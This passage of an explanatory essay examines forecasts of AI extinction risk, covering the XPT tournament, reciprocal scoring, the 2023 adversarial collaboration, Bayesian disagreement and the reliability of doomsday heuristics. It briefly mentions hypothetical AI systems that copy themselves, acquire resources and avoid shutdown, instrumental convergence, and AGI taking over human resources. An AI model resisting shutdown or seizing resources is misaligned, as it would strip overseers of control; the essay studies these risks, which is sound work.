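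Many of the more optimistic panellists relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind. He said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. OpenAI published its solution 20 months later. He was wrong about who would solve it first and slightly too optimistic about the date, but his estimate was much closer than the median expert's.

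### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback", which makes ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit. Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used, is an attempt to solve this problem by rewarding forecasters for how well they predict other forecasters' answers instead of the event itself.

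The method scores people on how well they guess others' answers. The idea is that if everyone else is working hard to find the truth, the best way to guess their answers is to do the same. Researchers tested the method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and its forecasts were as good as those from traditional scoring. Those questions had answers that careful people could get closer to by studying the evidence.

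Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict one another. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI extinction, because there may be too little evidence for effort to help much, and the XPT's published medians now give future participants an easy way to guess one another's answers. A superforecaster who privately puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5%, but knows that similar forecasters settled on 0.38% last time, should answer close to 0.38% if her reward depends on matching them. If all her colleagues privately moved to 5% and reasoned the same way, the group would keep reporting 0.38% and earning rewards for accuracy.

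The same thing could happen in a group of worried specialists whose earlier median was 20%. Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement with the group and can't detect an error the whole group shares. A reader should therefore ask whether a tournament figure is what participants believed or what they expected others to say. When participants give the two separately, only their own beliefs count as their p(doom).

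### What a poor record on AI progress implies

A poor record of forecasting AI progress is good evidence only about how far to trust the person's next forecast of AI progress. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well is likely to do so again. A person who has repeatedly been wrong in the same direction should adjust their forecasts or explain why the misses were bad luck.

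Many forecasters have adjusted their estimates of AI progress, though perhaps not by enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question that LEAP asked twice, about nine months apart, on how large AI's impact will be by 2040. The ten-level scale puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among panellists who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The later survey also asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert's answer was about 3 hours and 24 minutes, but before the survey closed in May, testers had already measured AI at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

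How much someone should change their p(doom) after such misses depends on how they arrived at it. Suppose Dora and Emil both put the risk of doom by 2100 at 1%. Dora thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, and a 20% chance of doom if someone does. Emil is sure that someone will build it, but he puts the chance of doom at 1% because he expects people to keep control of it. After seeing rapid progress, Dora raises her estimate of the chance that such AI will be built to 80%. If the rest of her view stays the same, her p(doom) rises to 0.8 × 20% = 16%, while Emil's is still 1%.

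The mathematical proofs and test scores don't show that Emil is wrong about control, though he could be badly wrong. A good record of predicting AI progress also doesn't show that a high p(doom) is accurate. The leaders of AI companies predicted the pace better than most people, but nobody has a record of estimating the chance of losing control of powerful AI. Likewise, a worried forecaster who expected superhuman AI by 2025 has to revise her dates, but may have little reason to change her risk estimate for 2100.

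It is therefore unfair to call someone's low p(doom) irrational only because they underestimated AI. The critic has to show that the low figure depended on the failed forecasts and that the person kept it anyway. If Dora still says 1% after accepting that powerful AI is likely, she should explain why, for example by citing new evidence that people can control it.

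## Whether lasting disagreement between forecasters shows irrationality

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT's superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on short-range questions, so neither group could settle their disagreement about AI by citing its record. Months of discussion didn't settle it either. Some people see this lasting disagreement as itself a sign of irrationality, because people who listen to each other and share their evidence should end up closer together. That criticism is about how the groups conducted the discussion, and it applies equally to both unless the critic can say who failed to listen.

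### Four months of paid persuasion

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers offered bonuses for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy, and used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody could check in time.

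The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the median AI expert's was 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the estimates were 2.13% and 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

The format may partly explain why the disagreement lasted. Participants had 59 questions to discuss, and the two groups met only after months of work, when some participants had lost energy. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before and needed more time to absorb them.

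### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a second attempt, an adversarial collaboration that the same institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

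Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a long introduction to the case for worry and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world's yearly output below $1 trillion for a million years. Permanent AI control of a large and prosperous human population would not count.

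| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Little of the change in estimates came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress. Only one mentioned learning more about a debated point, how often other species died out after humans appeared.

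Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. In a closing survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other group had written for itself. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one notable omission. The sceptics' list had nothing like the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

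### How the researchers scored a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their p(doom) would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the p(doom) implied by their answers if the event didn't happen.

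The researchers scored each question on "value of information", which is how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate, and "value of discrimination", which is how much the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's estimates. The question with the highest value of discrimination was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The figures below come from a typical pair of opponents, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael.

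| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(doom) now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| p(doom) after such a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| p(doom) if there is none | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combined the two people's probabilities for the finding by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, which is a point, or a little under 5%, smaller than the current gap. The official score, which uses a logarithmic measure, is 5.35%. The alarming finding would widen the gap between Blake and Yael. The gap is expected to narrow only because testers are more likely to find nothing, which would make Yael a little less worried.

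Coherence, rather than stubbornness, explains much of why the best available question is expected to narrow the gap so little. Yael's present credence has to equal the average of her possible later ones, so she can't expect to come down towards Blake. The expected gap is still 22.7 points using her own 31.5% probability for the finding, and 20.9 points using Blake's 15%. The expected convergence therefore comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the finding is. If two coherent people agree on a crux's probability, and the more worried one will stay more worried whatever the answer, neither can expect the answer to narrow the gap in percentage points.

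The sceptics' low estimates also left little room for change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. The median sceptic would have moved to 1% after METR's finding, but gave that finding only a 1% chance of occurring. The researchers also scored cruxes one at a time, so nobody knows how far a series of surprises would move either group.

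The groups also disagreed about whom to trust. For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named safety researchers halved their p(doom), the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. One sceptic explained that their response would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds. That is reasonable, although the sceptics were more willing to learn from superforecasters changing their minds.

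These forecasts are useful for judging people's reactions to the mathematical proofs of 2026. The project asked about AI solving novel mathematics problems by 2030. The median sceptic thought this 20% likely, and the median concerned participant 10%. The sceptics' median p(doom) was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned participants' median was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. If the proofs meet that question's terms, a sceptic whose p(doom) has barely changed since is responding as most sceptics said they would.

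### Closer over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in people's average rating of their lives below 4 out of 10. The medians were much closer:

| Period | Concerned participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
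| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time up to 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians for different questions needn't fit together.

Widening the list of outcomes narrowed the gap between the groups more than lengthening the period did. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider list over the same period, it was less than five times as high, and extending the date to 3023 lowered the ratio to 1.3. Much of the dispute is therefore about how bad things will get and how soon. But the milder outcomes don't close the gap by themselves. The concerned group put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100 at 32%, while the sceptics put it at 1%.

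Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by a median date of 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely. They still took the risk seriously, and one remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

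### Whether Bayesians would have converged

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the XPT's stalemate would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians sifting the evidence methodically. They find it less puzzling if the participants had limited rationality and looked for evidence to confirm their views, feeling freer to do so because nobody would soon prove them wrong.

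The best-known reason to expect Bayesians to converge is a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people have the same prior (their credences before seeing any evidence). Suppose also that their current credences in some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Aumann showed that the two credences must then be equal.

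The proof starts with all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge between the two people. One person's credence is the same in each situation, say 50%, whatever their private evidence, so their average credence across the situations is also 50%. The other person's credence likewise equals their own average. Both averages are the probability of the event given what is common knowledge, and people with the same prior must agree on that probability.

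For example, Farah and George both start by giving an event a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Farah then sees evidence with a Bayes factor of 9 and moves to 50%. George sees separate evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 and moves to 25%. When they tell each other their new figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Both multiply the original odds by 27, get 3 to 1, and arrive at 75%. They now agree on a figure higher than either had before, so Aumann's theorem is not an argument for averaging two estimates.

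The XPT didn't satisfy these assumptions. Participants could read each other's forecasts, but they had no guarantee that these were careful and honest, especially when reciprocal scoring rewarded them for predicting what others would say. More importantly, they probably had different priors. Rosenberg and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the XPT, give this as a reason why the 2023 groups kept disagreeing. The participants "started with different priors", and discussion gave them little new evidence about what AI would do.

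Consider Hana and Ivan, who start at 25% and 0.1%. They are both coherent, they see the same evidence, and they agree exactly on its Bayes factor:

| Bayes factor of the shared evidence | Hana | Ivan | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.2% | 0.01% | 3.2 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 |
| 10 | 77% | 1% | 76 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 50% | 49.7 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 1 |

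Hana's odds are 333 times Ivan's in every row. Strong evidence of danger, with a Bayes factor of 10, triples the gap between their probabilities. Their probabilities come close together only when the evidence is overwhelming or reassuring, and eight weeks of conversation is unlikely to produce evidence with a Bayes factor of 100,000. In practice, people also disagree about which way the evidence points. When asked how a year of more than 15% global economic growth by 2070 would affect the risk, ten of the 22 participants said it would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would do neither.

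How strongly lasting disagreement suggests bias depends on which Bayesians the critic compares biased reasoners with. Suppose, for illustration, that biased reasoners fail to converge 95% of the time, Bayesians with a shared prior 5% of the time, and Bayesians with very different priors 90% of the time. A failure to converge then favours bias over shared-prior Bayesians by 19 to 1, but over Bayesians with very different priors by only about 1.06 to 1.

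Karger and colleagues also point out that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. That is consistent with these believers looking for confirming evidence, but someone who finds an argument convincing can also reasonably expect it to convince others. And a bias among the most worried participants wouldn't explain why the superforecasters also kept to their forecasts.

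### Equals who disagree

Appealing to different priors can sound like an excuse, because anyone could justify any opinion that way. Two debates in philosophy bear on how much disagreement different priors can justify.

Epistemic peers are people who are equally well informed about a question and equally good at thinking about it. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. They are equally reliable at this, so each should take seriously the possibility that they made the mistake. Christensen and Adam Elga hold that peers should generally give each other's opinions about as much weight as their own. They argue that you can't dismiss your friend's answer merely because it differs from yours, since your own sum is in question.

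Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. If two friends add up a bill and one forgets the drinks while the other adds correctly, the bill supports the second friend's total, even if neither can yet tell who is right. Critics add that the view undermines itself, because by its own rule its supporters should be much less sure of it, given that able philosophers reject it.

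Even people who accept equal weight have to decide how to combine their forecasts. Two people at the final medians of 0.12% and 20% would both move to about 10% if they averaged their probabilities, but to 1.7% if they took the geometric mean of their odds.

Elga limits the view's reach. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected moral and factual questions, so neither regards the other as equally reliable on the subject. The same is true of AI risk. The two groups in 2023 also disagreed about how to use historical comparisons, how far to trust theory, and whose change of mind would count as evidence. On Elga's view, they were not obliged to split the difference. But almost anyone can use this reasoning to avoid learning from opponents. It is more convincing from someone who can name a flaw in the other side's method other than reaching the wrong answer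 about AI.

The other debate is whether a body of evidence supports exactly one credence. Roger White argues that it does. If the same evidence allowed both belief and disbelief, he says, forming an opinion by studying it would be no better than taking a pill that produced one or the other at random. Philosophers who think evidence can allow more than one credence, such as Gideon Rosen, point out that careful jurors who hear the same trial can reach different verdicts. They can answer White that a person with settled standards of evidence isn't choosing at random. Some people care most about not missing a truth and others about not believing a falsehood, and it is hard to prove either attitude mistaken.

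AI risk is a difficult case for anyone who thinks there is a single right answer, because the two groups start from such different observations. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. Both observations are true, and no accepted formula determines how much weight to give each. If White is right, at least one group has the wrong credence, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone, and people can get a hard question wrong without being careless.

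### Who takes part and which arguments they trust

Some of the disagreement existed before the forecasters began to argue. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This is a reason not to treat the experts' 3% as the view of AI specialists in general. It doesn't show that the experts reasoned poorly. People may join a community because its arguments persuaded them, though the people they spend time with also affect which arguments they hear.

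Selection matters even more in the 2023 project. The researchers recruited sceptics who had given figures below 1% in the XPT, which excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded to go higher. They chose the concerned participants partly for their ability to present that side's case. A debate between eleven people who had already resisted persuasion and eleven capable advocates was unlikely to end in agreement, so the stalemate is weak evidence of how open-minded most forecasters are.

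Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the deepest difference is over arguments with many steps. Sceptics said that extinction requires a long chain of things to go wrong, and that long chains rarely happen. The concerned group applied the same reasoning to survival, which they thought requires many things to go right. If an outcome needs five things to happen, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 3%. Someone who applies this calculation to extinction gets a p(doom) of about 3%, while someone who applies it to survival gets about 97%.

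Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether the concerned group's trust in theory is a general outlook or special pleading. One suggested checking whether these people also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they do, they may be mistaken, but they aren't making an exception for a favourite idea. Another thought they have to rely on theory, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs an argument for why the future will be different. A sceptic replied that long arguments about the future usually fail, whatever the reason for making them. The institute hopes to find out whether the difference persists in other debates, and until that is known, special pleading is only a suspicion.

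A more common explanation is that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and asked how well they knew various terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", a term for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, thought that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

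Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. About a tenth of those contacted replied. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and they could explain much of the correlation, since they know the terms from work and rarely think the risks overstated. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who already take the risks seriously may be more likely to learn the terms, just as believers in astrology are probably more likely to learn its vocabulary.

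The most concerned respondents also had a gap, knowing slightly less about standard machine learning. Field gave each respondent one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and found no reliable difference in their effects. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and their median forecast moved by 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity may explain why many AI researchers are unworried, but it can't explain the views of those eleven sceptics.

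### What would justify the charge

A critic who calls someone irrational for not converging needs evidence about what that person did with the arguments. The cruxes provide some, because participants said how much particular outcomes would change their forecasts. The median sceptic said that METR's finding would raise their p(doom) from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant said that reaching the end of 2030 without such a finding would lower theirs from 25% to about 23%. Anyone on either side who committed to such a change and doesn't make it once the condition is met owes an explanation.

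The explanation may be good, because these commitments were rough. The researchers twice asked what people would think if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group gave a median p(doom) of 37% in that case. After about an hour on a similar question, they gave 17%, which was below their initial forecast. The timing of an objection helps to distinguish second thoughts from evasion. In 2023 one sceptic objected that an AI might pass METR's test "only barely", without being dangerous, which was a fair point to raise in advance. A sceptic who had accepted the test and found this flaw only after an AI passed it would look much worse, as would a worried person who decided in 2031 that the test had never been important.

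Misstating the other side's view is also a fault, and a critic can easily check for it by asking whether opponents would accept the summary as their own. A sceptic who says that worried people assume AI will hate humanity fails this test, because many of the concerned participants argued that an AI could kill people as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for some other goal. A worried person who says that superforecasters have never engaged with the arguments also fails it, at least for the nine who took part in 2023.

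A double standard is the other thing to look for. Someone who rejects the case for doom because it has too many steps shouldn't rely on an equally long argument that companies will notice the danger, governments will respond in time and the safeguards will hold. Likewise, someone who discounts the superforecasters because they all think alike should ask how many of their own sources belong to the same social circle.

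## Dismissing AI doom because past doomsday predictions failed

Few people will ever spend 80 hours on AI risk, as the median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did, and many use a shortcut instead. They ignore anyone who predicts the end of the world, because people have predicted it for thousands of years and it hasn't happened. Under ecological rationality, quick and crude rules are acceptable if they work well where people use them, and this one has been right every time so far. Worried people nonetheless tend to call it lazy.

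### Why a crude rule can be a good one

Dismissing all doomsday predictions takes no time or expertise, and it protects people from manipulation. A preacher who wants his followers' savings has good reason to threaten them with the largest disaster he can think of, and most listeners can't find the mistake in a clever argument. Someone who dismisses all such claims before hearing the details won't be persuaded to give him money.

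In *The rationality wars*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2024) argues that being rational means functioning well in the world, not being internally consistent. Simple rules can serve this goal better than elaborate calculations. *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer, 2019) gives the example of managers predicting which customers will buy again. Experienced managers assume that anyone who has bought nothing for nine months won't. In one test, this rule was more accurate than a complex statistical model that used more of the data.

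Ignoring information can make predictions more accurate if it lowers variance by more than it raises squared bias, since average squared error = bias² + variance + noise. Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they vary for reasons unrelated to the truth. If one doomsday claim in a hundred is true, someone who gives every claim 0% has a bias of one percentage point, which adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the error. A gullible person who fully believes one claim in a hundred, depending on the speaker's charm, has no bias, because their average belief is 1%. But their variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which adds 99 times as much error as the first person's bias. Most people who tried to judge each claim on its merits would probably do better than the gullible person, but not necessarily better than the one who ignored them all.

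### Where the rule works badly

Gigerenzer says in *Why Heuristics Work* that the study of ecological rationality should identify where a rule fails as well as where it succeeds. The nine-month rule's environment gives it three advantages that the doomsday rule lacks: customers behave in much the same way from year to year, managers soon find out when they are wrong, and each mistake loses one customer.

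The perfect failure record of past doomsday predictions is a good guide to new ones only while the relevant conditions stay the same. City AM's *Risk savvy*, an article about one of Gigerenzer's books, retells his story of a turkey that grows more confident each time the farmer brings food. After 100 days the turkey is almost certain that the farmer has come to feed it, but then the farmer kills it for Christmas. Most failed prophecies likewise date from centuries when nobody could have built anything capable of killing everyone. But the story doesn't show that AI is dangerous. It could be used to support any warning, so a sceptic can fairly ask for evidence that the world has changed in a relevant way.

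Feedback is also poor, because people learn that the rule has failed only when it is too late. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. The queen punishes honest volcanologists for their occasional false alarms and promotes rivals who secretly consult a rock bearing the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". After 500 years only the rivals are left, and then the volcano erupts. The chance of 500 quiet years in a row was 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61%, so the rivals' perfect record would have been only about 1.6 times as likely if the volcano could never erupt.

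Alexander adds that experts who secretly rely on the same rule can make everyone overconfident. A person who is 99.9% sure that a threat isn't real might become 99.999% sure after hearing several experts agree, even though none of the experts has looked at the evidence. Someone who cites scientists' lack of alarm about AI should therefore check whether those scientists studied the arguments or merely recalled that doomsday predictions fail.

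Gigerenzer separates a rule's hit rate, the share of real cases it catches, from its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Someone who dismisses every doomsday claim has a rate of zero for both. If one claim in a thousand is true, that person is right 99.9% of the time but misses the one real disaster.

In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends rules that almost always work. He argues that such a rule is a valuable default for a person who drops it when the evidence is strong enough. For example, a night guard who assumes that every noise is the wind will nearly always be right, and will still get up on hearing someone smash the furniture. A rule of dismissing doomsday predictions is much easier to defend if it allows exceptions of this kind.

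### What a hundred failures prove

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event, even one that has never happened. If the event has occurred s times in n cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If 100 doomsday claims have all been false, the chance that the next one is true is 1/102, or about 1%. The rule assumes that every frequency between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, and that nothing distinguishes the new claim from the old ones. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to frequencies near 0 and 1, puts the chance at 0.5/101, or about 0.5%.

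The record of failed doomsday predictions is strong evidence that such predictions rarely come true. If 4.5% of them were true, the chance of seeing 100 false ones in a row would be only about 1%. But 100 failures in a row would be likely whether one in a thousand were true or one in a million, so the record doesn't show which rate is right. A sceptic who gives AI doom a one in a million chance needs another argument for a number that low.

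A person can also disbelieve a warning and still have good reason to act on it. As with the council's flood barrier, acting is worthwhile if the probability multiplied by the harm avoided is greater than the cost. Suppose an engineer with a 1% chance of being right warns a town that its dam will burst tonight. Leaving would cost the residents £2 million and avoid £500 million of harm if the dam burst. Since 1% of £500 million is £5 million, they should leave, even though they will almost certainly return to find the dam standing. If leaving cost £10 million, they should stay, because the cost would be greater than the £5 million expected benefit.

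The benefit of a measure against AI risk is only the harm that it would prevent. A law that reduced a 1% risk of doom to 0.9% would avoid a tenth of the expected harm. If it didn't reduce the risk, the size of the danger wouldn't justify the law.

This calculation can also allow the manipulation the rule was meant to stop. If any probability counts, however small, the preacher can always describe a disaster large enough to justify handing over the money. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and Alexander admits that nobody has a good theory of where it begins. A probability of 1% is far higher than in the usual examples, though people can still disagree about what level of risk is tolerable.

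### Which failures to count

All of these figures depend on the reference class, the set of past cases someone compares with AI. Mowshowitz notes that a rock inscribed "your perpetual motion machine does not work" would always be right, but a rule of rejecting every idea that sounds ridiculous would sometimes be wrong. The accuracy of the doomsday rule similarly depends on what counts as a doomsday claim.

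Religious prophecy is the class of failed predictions most damaging to AI warnings. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religion, compares hopes of uploading minds into machines with early Christian hopes of new bodies in a new world. It proposes that anyone who wants to escape comparison with failed prophets must show that their prediction differs clearly from the prophets' and explain why the difference makes it credible. Climate scientists pass this test because they have made checkable predictions. In one review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and ten matched the observed rate. The student thinks AI researchers fail the test because they have repeatedly promised too much. Japan's Fifth Generation project, for example, cost $850 million and ended in disappointment in 1992.

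The test is reasonable, but the evidence against AI researchers is weaker now because forecasters have mostly underestimated AI in recent years. Climate models also succeeded at predicting temperatures, not the end of civilisation, so success with smaller predictions about AI should count in the same way. Resemblance to religion is weak evidence by itself. Ryan Briggs, who made a similar comparison, called the resemblance "at minimum an exceptional coincidence". He also relayed a reader's alternative explanation, that the risk may be real but so strange that people describe it with stories they already know.

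Past technology panics are a poor comparison for predictions of AI doom. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead wires after one electrocuted a repairman in 1889. But these were fears of local harm, and the fear of wires was justified, so adding them to a list of failed doomsday predictions doesn't make the list more relevant to AI.

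Lists of failed doomsday predictions can include real dangers that people prevented. Programmers spent years correcting the two-digit dates that threatened to make computers fail in January 2000, and their success made the warnings look silly. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, checked 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had acted against a risk that wasn't real. They confirmed only four as false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled.

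Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk didn't exist. They excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no regulator acted on it. Their study therefore doesn't show that only 4 in 88 alarms are false. It is better evidence that people who compile lists of false alarms often don't check them.

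Warnings of mass death have a mixed record. Alexander's examples of warnings that came true include the Second World War and AIDS. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, gives examples of correct warnings about smaller disasters. Before Hurricane Katrina, for instance, the scientist Ivor van Heerden concluded from storm-surge models that the levees around New Orleans were inadequate. Clarke and his co-author R. P. Eddy developed a "Cassandra Coefficient" to identify people like him in advance, based on the expert, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics.

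Picking out successful warnings is as misleading as picking out failed ones. One reader of Clarke's article pointed out that anyone who predicted a slump in every major city would be right about a few. In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor says Clarke and Eddy chose their warnings fairly well but doubts that they explain how they did it.

### From one in ten thousand to one in six

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, compares several reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across the board. The estimates below are for human extinction within fifty years:

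| Past cases used for comparison | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species arrived | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from existing AI systems, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
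| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff concludes that the probability of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one uses these classes. The ordinary mean across the classes is about 4%, but the geometric mean, which gives more weight to very small numbers, is about 0.03%.

The estimates for species depend heavily on a judgement about which species are relevant, even though the facts about extinct animals stay the same. About half of the species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, which suggests a 50% risk if humans are the only relevant example of a more intelligent newcomer. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so counting all eight gives 6%. Counting all 450 or so primate species gives 0.1%.

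The estimates for inventions have a different weakness. Because no invention has ever caused human extinction, they depend mainly on the starting assumption and on how many inventions seemed threatening. Under Freitas-Groff's starting assumption, seven such inventions imply about a 6% chance that the next one will cause extinction, and 81 imply about 0.6%.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which one a person must rely on to defend a given figure. To put the chance of extinction well below 1 in 10,000, a person has to treat AI much like an asteroid, while putting it above 50% requires either specific arguments about AI or the fate of the large animals, without spreading the blame over other apes.

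The same survey suggests that AGI would take over between 5% and 60% of the resources that people now control, so its comparisons give more reason to expect people to lose power than to go extinct. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and recommends adjusting the figures for other evidence.

### The coffee argument

Some people offer one example instead of statistics. In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discusses a social media thread whose message was roughly that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. He calls this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and tries to find a version of it that works.

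People who cite a failed doomsday prediction might mean that technologies rarely go wrong, but people make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. They might mean that confident warnings can be mistaken, but hardly anyone denies that. Or they might want to remind listeners of all the other scares that proved unfounded. Alexander answers that listeners can just as easily recall dangers that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. The reminder is useful only if someone shows that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has done this or could.

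How the speaker found the example also matters. Someone looking for a harmless scare will find one whether 90% of scares are harmless or only 10%, so the example has a Bayes factor of 1 and should change nobody's mind. A randomly chosen scare that proved harmless would be slightly informative, because that result is 1.8 times as likely if 90% of scares are harmless as it is if 50% are.

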